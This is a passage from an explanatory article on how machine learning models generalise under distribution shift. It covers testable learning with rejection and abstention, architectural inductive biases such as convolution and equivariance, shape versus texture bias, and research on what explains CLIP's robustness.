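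A developer who knows less about the true function can draw only weaker conclusions about new inputs. The line and the cubic curve from the first section both pass through the last training point, where x = 2 and the answer is 2. If the developer knows only that the slope is never steeper than 1.5 in either direction, the answer at x = 3 must lie between 0.5 and 3.5, which rules out the curve's value of 9. At x = 10, the possible range widens to between −10 and 14.

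Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen found that noise can provide information about inputs beyond the training data. The usual model adds noise to the answer, as in y = g(x) + noise. They studied a method called engression under the model y = g(x + noise), which adds noise to the input before applying an always increasing function g. Suppose nobody has set an oven above 200 degrees, but its actual temperature varies by up to 10 degrees around the setting. Some bread baked at a setting of 200 was really baked at 210. The spread of the results at the edge of the data therefore contains information about g up to 210, which a method that fits only the average result would discard. If the variation came from judges who scored the bread differently, the spread would contain no information about hotter ovens.

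### Learners that may decline

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, changed what the learner has to deliver. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either rejects the test inputs as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most a chosen ε.
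- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the first condition by rejecting every input. In the basic version, a single rule from a known class gives the correct answer for both training and test inputs.

Suppose the correct rule divides a plane along a straight line through the origin, and the training data determine the line's direction to within one degree either way. The answer is then in doubt only in two opposite wedges of two degrees each, so the learner counts the test inputs that fall in them. If 0.5% do, it can accept with an error of at most about 0.5%, even if most of the other test inputs come from a part of the plane where training inputs were rare. It can extrapolate to that part because it knows the boundary is a straight line through the origin. If half of the test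 inputs fall in the wedges, it rejects.

For richer classes of rules, Klivans and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Compute the test inputs' moments, which are the averages of products of up to k input features. Reject if any moment differs too much from the training distribution's.
2. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the training data and classify by its sign.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs. The correct rule jumps between −1 and 1, so it isn't a low-degree polynomial. The proof therefore requires one polynomial that is never below the rule and another that is never above it, with a small average squared gap between them on the training inputs. The gap stays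 small on the test inputs, which keeps the fitted polynomial close to the correct rule there. Practical shift tests also compare training inputs with new ones, but they usually give no guarantee about the classifier's error.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the test inputs, but it requires a convenient training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a suitable class of rules. Monotone rules, in which switching a feature on never changes the answer from yes to no, are too rich a class. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning them takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when d, the number of features, is large. This minimum doubles with every 25 features added. If no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, their general theorem allows an error of 32λ + ε, so a λ of 2% would permit an error of 64%. Later work reduced the constant, and the standard requirement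 is now λ plus the best training error in the class, plus ε.

Moment matching can also reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, designed learners that accept moderate shifts, and others that abstain only on individual inputs. The second kind follows PQ learning, a framework that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020. If 10% of the test inputs come from somewhere new and the rest are distributed as in training, such a learner abstains on at most 10% + ε of the test inputs, so a hospital would still get readings for most of its X-rays instead of none.

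How rarely the learner abstains affects how accurate it can promise to be. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split λ into the joint model's training error and its test error. If the learner may abstain on a fraction η of training inputs, their limit on the rate of accepted but wrong answers is

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε

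where opt is the best training error in the class. With all three errors at 1% and η at 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε. Their algorithm repeatedly removes regions where test inputs are much more common than training inputs. It doesn't require the remaining distributions to match, and it shouldn't. If training inputs spread evenly over −1 to 1 and test inputs over 0 to 1, the test inputs are merely twice as dense in a region that training covered, and the learner ought to accept them. For some classes of rules the new algorithm reduces the running time from exponential in the number of features to polynomial.

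The early results covered only yes-or-no answers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended testable learning to networks that output numbers. The running time is polynomial for smooth networks with one hidden layer when the training inputs are bounded and well behaved. For general networks, the bound on running time grows extremely fast with the number of layers, so the result is still far from a guarantee for a modern image classifier.

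The assumption of a convenient training distribution is hard to drop. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that when nothing is known about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has, in effect, detected a difference between test and training inputs. Their method combines many of these weak detections to divide the inputs into regions, and abstains in regions that consist almost entirely of test inputs. Computer scientists already believed that abstaining on single inputs was intractable even for rules with a flat boundary, so rejecting whole test sets is now believed to be intractable for these rules too. The difficulty disappears for them if, before receiving the test set, the learner can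 request the correct answers for inputs it chooses.

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help with concept shift. Klivans and colleagues (2023) consider a case where the test inputs are distributed exactly as in training, but every correct answer is reversed. The learner must accept these inputs to satisfy completeness, because without labels they look the same as inputs with no shift. Its classifier is then wrong on almost all of them. The guarantee still holds, but only because λ is 1, which puts an error of 100% within the limit. Klivans and colleagues call the case contrived, and complete reversals are surely rare. But a partial change in the answers, such as a new diagnostic criterion, is just as undetectable until someone labels examples from the new conditions.

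## What does a model's architecture assume about unseen data?

The learner that extrapolated across a plane did so safely because the correct boundary was known to be a straight line. Nobody knows anything that exact about photographs of cats, but a developer who chooses an architecture (the arrangement of a network's units and connections) still makes assumptions about images outside the training set. In image recognition, the best-known of these assumptions is built into convolution.

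### One filter for the whole image

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A dense layer, like those in ALVINN, connects every input to every output, so one that turns this image into an output of the same size has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Each weight connects one input position to one output position, so if cats' ears appear only in the top left of the training images, training never adjusts the weights for the bottom right to detect ears.

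A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, this cuts the count to 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights. The layer also uses the same 25 weights, called a filter, at every position, which reduces the count to 25. (These counts leave out the constants that layers usually add and assume a border of zeros around the image.) Real layers apply many filters side by side, but 32 filters still have only 800 weights.

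Sharing the weights amounts to assuming that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it appears. Take a one-dimensional image and a filter that subtracts each number from the next:

- 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, 0, 0
- 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 0, 5, 0, 0

When the edge moved one step to the right, so did the response. This property, called equivariance, means that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way, or f(Tx) = T f(x), where T is the shift. A filter that has learned to detect an ear in one place therefore detects it everywhere. The maximum output is 5 both before and after the shift, so it is invariant. Invariance suits a network that only has to decide whether there is a cat in the picture.

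Practical networks have these properties only approximately. Many keep only every second output to save computation. Keeping the first, third and fifth outputs above leaves 0, 0, 0 in one case and 0, 5, 0 in the other, so a shift of one step can remove the edge from the result. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed in 2018 that moving an image by a single pixel could change a trained network's answer, and they traced the problem largely to these discarded outputs.

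### When position and rotation matter

ALVINN's steering output had to change with the road's position, so equivariance would have suited it. An invariant network couldn't have steered, because it would have given the same output wherever the road appeared. Convolution wouldn't have solved ALVINN's problem with the ditch. A shared filter would have detected the ditch on either side, but the learned link between the ditch's position and the steering direction would still have been wrong on the return trip.

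Ordinary convolution also does not account for rotation. A filter for vertical edges gives no response to a horizontal one, so the network needs training examples in each orientation. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling built a network that applies every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. On randomly rotated handwritten digits its error was 2.3%, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary convolutional network.

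Whether rotation invariance is a good assumption depends on the task. A tissue slide has no right way up, so a tumour detector loses nothing by treating all orientations alike. But a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a fully rotation-invariant network couldn't tell them apart. Even a correct symmetry helps only with the changes it describes, so rotated filters don't protect a tumour detector against the different colours of a new hospital's slides.

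### Vision transformers and the amount of data

The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, drops most of these restrictions. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted average of information from all the patches, using weights computed from the patches' contents, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer. The network also learns a list of numbers for each position, but at the start of training these lists contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

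When trained on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images, the best transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best comparable convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

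Later results with both small and large datasets weaken that conclusion. Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%, mainly through heavier data augmentation and other changes to training. Cropping and shifting images builds into the data some of the assumption that convolution builds into the weights, so the training still relied on that assumption. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on up to four billion images. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as transformers trained with similar computing power. Convolution helps a lot when data are scarce and doesn't seem to hurt much when they are plentiful.

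All of these percentages describe accuracy on ImageNet's own test images. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) compared architectures under shifts whose size they could set. They used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a small, realistic picture of a given class, such as a car. In one of their three kinds of shift, the training codes came from one half of a sphere and the test codes from the same half rotated by some angle. They measured a shift's intensity as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region, so a rotation of 45 degrees has an intensity of one quarter. This measure ignores how densely the codes fill each region, so the real difference may be larger.

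The shifted images look much the same to a person, yet every classifier that Friedman and Chowers trained on the restricted region lost accuracy on them. They changed the training data in two ways for a small convolutional network called ResNet20:

| Training images for ResNet20 | Effect on the loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Twice as many, from the same half of the sphere | Practically none |
| From the whole range of codes | The loss disappeared |

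The network in the second row no longer faced a shift, so its success is unsurprising. The first row is more useful because it separates the number of examples from the range of conditions they cover. Augmentation also reduced the losses, probably by widening that range, but a drop of around ten percentage points remained.

Friedman and Chowers also compared four classifiers that they ranked from weak to strong inductive bias for images: a support vector machine (an older method that compares inputs by their distance), an MLP-Mixer (which mixes information between patches through dense layers), a vision transformer and ResNet20. Stronger biases went with smaller losses, and ResNet20 did best. This is decent evidence for small training sets, but it can't show how a transformer trained on hundreds of millions of images would rank. The training sets were the size of CIFAR-10, a standard collection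 with 50,000 training images, and transformers do poorly with so few images even without a shift.

### AlphaFold and the symmetries of molecules

Rotational symmetry is more exact for molecules than for photographs, because turning a whole molecule doesn't change its structure. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had this symmetry built in. It treated each amino acid, the building block of a protein, as a rigid frame with a position and an orientation, and its calculations gave equivalent results however the protein was turned.

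AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped the frames and the equivariance. It starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. Its developers randomly rotated and moved the training structures so that the network would learn the symmetry from examples. The simpler design could also handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which have no amino acids to attach frames to. On a benchmark of proteins with drug-like molecules, however, 4.4% of its predictions got the handedness of a molecule wrong, giving a mirror-image arrangement of atoms, and some predictions placed atoms on top of each other. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate overall, but so much else had changed that the comparison doesn't show how much dropping equivariance mattered.

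Johann Brehmer and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2024, on predicting how rigid objects move when they interact. Equivariant transformers needed fewer examples than ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones closed that gap when they trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the examples. When both had the same computing budget, the equivariant networks did better at every budget tested. Simon Batzner and colleagues reported in 2021 that their equivariant network for modelling forces between atoms outperformed existing models while using up to a thousand times less training data.

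However, Yuyang Wang and colleagues at Apple found in 2023 that large networks without built-in rotational symmetry beat specialised equivariant ones at generating the shapes of small molecules. They argued that scale and a simple design matter more than built-in symmetry. The two positions are closer than they look, because an equivariant layer often takes more computation and is harder to enlarge, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between exact symmetry and a bigger network.

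Accuracy on familiar kinds of molecule doesn't show how well a network will handle unfamiliar ones. An equivariant network treats a rotated input consistently even if the input is unlike anything in training, whereas a network that learned the symmetry from rotated examples does so, at best, for inputs resembling those examples.

### A preference for simple functions

Designers choose convolution and equivariance deliberately. Networks also have preferences that nobody wrote down, and a single unit is enough to show one. Let the unit have two inputs, each +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive. There are 16 possible rules for two such inputs. If the weights and the constant are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the rules come up with these probabilities:

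| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| Singles out one of the four combinations, such as "both are +1" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 0% |

With no preference, each rule would have a probability of 6.25%. The unit favours the simplest rules before it has received any data.

A network with more layers can represent all the rules, but it is still biased towards simple ones. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this bias in 2018 on networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, which allows 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They repeatedly drew random weights, listed the 128 answers each network gave, and measured a rule's complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list. Simple rules turned up many orders of magnitude more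 often than they would have if all rules were equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes.

The preference helps when the correct rule is simple. When Louis and other colleagues later weakened it by drawing larger initial weights, the trained networks made more mistakes on new inputs if the target was simple. The architecture also affects extrapolation. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise, computes a function made of straight pieces. After its last bend the function continues in a straight line, so it can't follow the cubic curve from the first section far beyond the training points.

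Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 how the same preference can do harm. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so that either half was enough to give the answer. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, although the photographs still contained the answer. The networks had relied on the digit because it was easier to learn, not because it was a better cue in the training data.

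### Measuring a preference from behaviour

The stacked images can measure which of two cues a model prefers because the cues agree in training and the researchers then separate them. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) turns this idea into a general protocol adapted from psychology. Suppose a learner receives green diamonds labelled "dax" and purple circles labelled "fep", and then has to label a green circle. Colour and shape predict the training labels equally well, so the training data don't determine which label is correct. If the correct label depends on colour, the learner's preference is its accuracy on green circles minus 0.5. A score of 0.5 means it always follows colour, and −0.5 means it always follows shape.

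Next, Dasgupta and colleagues add purple diamonds, also labelled "fep". A learner that looks for a minimal rule can now infer that shape is irrelevant, since both shapes occur with the same label. The new examples don't help a learner that goes by overall resemblance, because the green circle still resembles the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape. To measure reliance on overall resemblance, they compare the result with that of training on diamonds only, in both colours.

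Standard neural networks tended to generalise by resemblance to their training examples. They did worse on green circles when the training data included purple circles than when it included no circles. Adding variety to the training data can therefore hurt performance if the added examples all share one combination of features.

### Texture and shape

A network classifying photographs can also rely on either of two cues, since a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to shape and could account for people's judgements of it. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two cues conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints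 one image with the surface of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. Other images, described in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), included a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces.

For images that mix one object's shape with another's texture, shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 96%, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22%. Further tests removed cues instead of mixing them. The Register (2019) reports that people and networks both recognised nearly all images that kept shape and texture, but the networks did much worse when the texture changed or disappeared. Texture is a good cue in photographs but useless in cartoons and silhouettes, so the networks' preference for it does little harm until the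 conditions change.

Changing the training data can reverse a network's preference for texture over shape without changing its architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on images with randomly swapped textures, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Much larger models have also shown a strong shape bias without such training. A 22-billion-parameter transformer that Google researchers presented in 2023 scored 87%, and an image generator that other researchers used as a classifier scored 99%.

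Scores like these can make scale look closer to solving the problem than it is, because shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes tests with texture-substituted images of three-dimensional models. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five top-performing networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias is therefore 35/(35 + 27), or 56%, although they missed the shape in about two-thirds of trials. People who were asked for the shape got it right in 87% of trials. Unlike the people, the networks weren't told which cue to use, but *Three-dimensional shape cues* points out that 87% is still more than the networks' shape and texture answers combined (62%).

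*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes an absolute score for how well a model recognises overall shape. Each pair of test images arranges the same local pieces into two different objects. A model must recognise both objects, which it can't do from local texture alone. Of the 86 models tested, transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text scored highest.

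Another large comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the altered images included:

- black silhouettes with no internal detail
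- patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline
- many small copies of an object filling the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the overall outline

None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reports that one cat was classified as a "crossword puzzle". These silhouettes contain no competing texture, so a high shape bias on mixed images doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an outline by itself.

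Researchers disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the architecture and argues that neither more data nor augmentation will fix purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes from input to output without loops. A plausible mechanism is that a network can detect local texture from its first layer but needs many layers to combine information from across an image. With 5 by 5 filters, an output in the first layer depends on a patch five pixels wide, and each further layer adds four pixels, so it takes seven layers before one output can depend on the full width of even a 28-pixel image. The retrained ResNet-50 is evidence against Kayyam's position, though perhaps not decisive, because a network can use short stretches of outline without representing the whole shape.

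Tests with fragmented drawings provide evidence for the influence of data. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people and 1,038 networks to recognise objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, from pieces of their outlines. Most networks did barely better than chance, but those trained on around five billion images came closer to people. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) suggests on this basis that joining fragments into contours may be learned from large-scale data, without an inbuilt mechanism. The kind of data may matter too. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views, together with information about the viewer's movement, match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.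 These results don't contradict those on silhouettes, because they concern the structure of objects in space.

Doshi (2025) found that standard feed-forward convolutional networks trained to recognise objects don't group aligned edges into long contours, but can learn to do so through fine-tuning. The architecture therefore allows this ability, but ordinary training on photographs doesn't produce it, presumably because the networks can already recognise the objects by their texture.

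## How much robustness comes from the training data?

To find out how much of a model's robustness comes from its training data, researchers have to compare models that also differ in overall accuracy. A standard way to do this came from an experiment on whether a decade of work on the same test images had inflated ImageNet scores.

### A second ImageNet test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set as similar to the original as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, chose images from a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was lower on the new images for every model, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012,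 from 56.5% to 44.0%.

With 10,000 images, chance could shift a model's accuracy by about one point in either direction. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than most older networks, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies.

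The two accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 80% on the old test set should therefore score about 69% on the new one, whatever its architecture. Later work found similar lines for many other shifts and named the pattern "accuracy on the line". The pattern has exceptions, including shifts where models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution.

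### Effective robustness

Rohan Taori and colleagues used such lines in 2020 to define effective robustness:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to baseline models, usually trained on ImageNet. (Researchers often fit it after replacing each accuracy a with ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) In the following invented example, the line predicts that accuracy on sketches is 30 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

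| Invented model | ImageNet | Sketches, predicted | Sketches, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| D | 35% | 5% | 20% | +15 |

Model B beats A on sketches, but only by as much as its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. Model C does better on sketches than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, so it has effective robustness. Model D is model A with half its answers replaced by random guesses from a thousand classes. It is less accurate than A on both tests, but it has the same effective robustness as C because the shift doesn't lower the accuracy of random guesses. High effective robustness therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also good on both tests.

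### CLIP and five possible causes

For years, hardly any training method produced much effective robustness on natural shifts. Then in 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which learned from 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the list for each image close to the list for its own caption and pushes it away from the lists for other captions. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence has the list closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples for the task.

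The largest CLIP model matched a standard network's accuracy of 76% on ImageNet but scored 60% on sketches, compared with the standard network's 25%. It had several advantages at once, so the comparison doesn't reveal which one mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates:

- the size of the training set
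- the training distribution
- captions as the training signal
- sentences in place of class labels at test time
- the contrastive loss, which compares matching and non-matching pairs

Earlier experiments had already ruled out training set size as the explanation. Training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves the model on the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift.

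To test whether captions make networks more robust, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They used this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, to train some networks on the captions and others on the class labels of the same images. Both groups followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP's. The networks trained on the original captions reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this comparison covers only the lower part of the line.

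A second experiment removed most of the language and kept the varied images. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class, using only the class as a label. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

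The last two candidate explanations also failed. In more than a hundred experiments with different test sentences, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as in model D. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, because developers can collect varied images from the web without paying anyone to label them.

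Later evidence suggests that captions have some effect. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* that CLIP models consistently did better under shift than label-trained classifiers in a similar set-up, and suggested richer captions as a possible reason. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, training on captions produced more robust models on one set of 100 ImageNet classes, but training on labels produced more robust models on the full thousand classes and when data were scarcer. The effect of language seems to depend on the dataset, which makes it hard to see language as the main cause of CLIP's large gains.

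### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

OpenAI didn't train CLIP on ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet isn't really an in-distribution test for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection that Fang and colleagues had used. The YFCC models appeared more robust when accuracy under shift was predicted from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was predicted from accuracy on a test set held out from YFCC.

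Shi and colleagues therefore predicted out-of-distribution accuracy from both home test sets at once, which replaces the fitted line with a plane. They also made comparisons with models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The apparent gains over ImageNet models nearly vanished:

| Average effective robustness | ImageNet as the only in-distribution test | Both home test sets |
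|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |

The plane also fitted the results much better. In the LAION comparison, it accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy on sketches, compared with 28% for the line.

Web data still has a practical advantage, because a LAION model gets more sketches right than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. But adjusting for accuracy on LAION's held-out images undermines the idea that the LAION model loses less accuracy outside its own training distribution. The adjustment may go too far, since those held-out images presumably include some drawings, and adjusting for accuracy on them could remove part of the effect under study. It also requires knowledge of the training data, so researchers can't apply it to OpenAI's own models, whose data are private.

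### Had CLIP already trained on sketches?

A simpler objection is that a collection of 400 million web images probably contains many images like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of drawings. ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with near duplicates. Common objects may be easier to recognise and more frequent on the web, so these figures alone don't establish that similar training images caused the difference.

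To test the cause directly, they retrained the model after removing the web images closest to the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images, and CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Very similar images therefore explained only about five points of a 36-point advantage, so Fang and colleagues' conclusion largely holds.

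However, the deletion left many other drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, survived a combined version of this deletion covering six test sets.

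They then set out to remove the whole style. After labelling 19,000 web images by hand, they trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and kept only images that it confidently identified as photographs. This left 57 million images. They trained CLIP on these and on two other collections of the same size:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
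| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by almost half when they were removed from the training data. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't obviously make up for the missing renditions. Removing the renditions didn't reduce effective robustness on shifted test sets made of photographs, such as those showing objects in unusual positions.

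Training on web data makes CLIP better at recognising sketches largely because the data contain drawings, so the sketch test isn't very far out of distribution for CLIP. Its gains on unusual photographs don't depend on drawings.

### Learning a style from other styles

Kempf and colleagues examined how much robustness remains when a style is missing from the training data. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs combined with different selections from five other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles). They gave every model the same test on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

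| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 19.5% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches of other objects that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

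Adding variety in other styles closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. The model did generalise to an unfamiliar style, but it performed much better when its training data included sketches of the tested objects.

In the third row, adding sketches made the result slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a limited set of objects, the model can treat the sketch style as evidence for those objects. A model trained on sketches of cats that has seen dogs only in photographs may call a sketched dog a cat. Replacing those sketches with ones of objects outside the list of possible answers removed the misleading cue and raised accuracy to 36.9%.

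The failure was more drastic for doodles. A model that also trained on all the other styles recognised 50.7% of doodles of objects it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. Its internal calculations for doodles shared fewer units with those for other styles, so what it had learned about an object from photographs apparently helped little with doodles.

### Mixing and filtering web data

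In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on data from six sources and found that no source was best for every shift. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

A half-and-half mixture of LAION and YFCC produced models whose line fell between those of the two sources. Suppose, hypothetically, that models with 40% accuracy on ImageNet score 30% on sketches if trained on one source and 20% if trained on the other. A model trained on the mixture with the same ImageNet accuracy would score in between, perhaps 25%. Using all of both sources, which doubled the total to 30 million images, didn't change the pattern. The extra images can raise accuracy on both tests, but they move the model along the intermediate line rather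 than up to the better one.

Nguyen and colleagues got the same line by training a separate model on each source and averaging the two models' outputs. This suggests that a model trained on both sources behaves roughly like an average of the two separate models. If one source is more useful for learning about sketches, adding examples from the other reduces the more useful source's influence.

Kempf and colleagues' gains from variety are consistent with this. They added styles that the photographs lacked, whereas Nguyen and colleagues combined broad web collections that each already covered many styles. Even in Kempf and colleagues' experiments, some added styles slightly reduced accuracy on the tested style. Whether an addition helps depends on which conditions it covers and how much other useful data it displaces.

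Filtering, the opposite strategy, often uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption, then discards pairs with low scores. DataComp, a benchmark that Samir Gadre and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes the training procedure and lets researchers compete by choosing the data. From a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, its organisers kept 1.4 billion that had high CLIP scores and resembled ImageNet's training images. A model trained on these pairs reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for an OpenAI model with the same architecture and training compute.

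Choosing training images that resemble ImageNet helps on ImageNet, so that score alone is weak evidence of robustness. DataComp also scores models on dozens of other test sets. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 100 million LAION images that were roughly as useful for training as a set twice as large, but they selected the images by similarity to six test sets, so the discarded half might have been useful for other tasks. A CLIP-based filter may also discard images that the older model handles poorly, and some of those could be especially useful for training a new model.

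### Augmentation and domain randomisation

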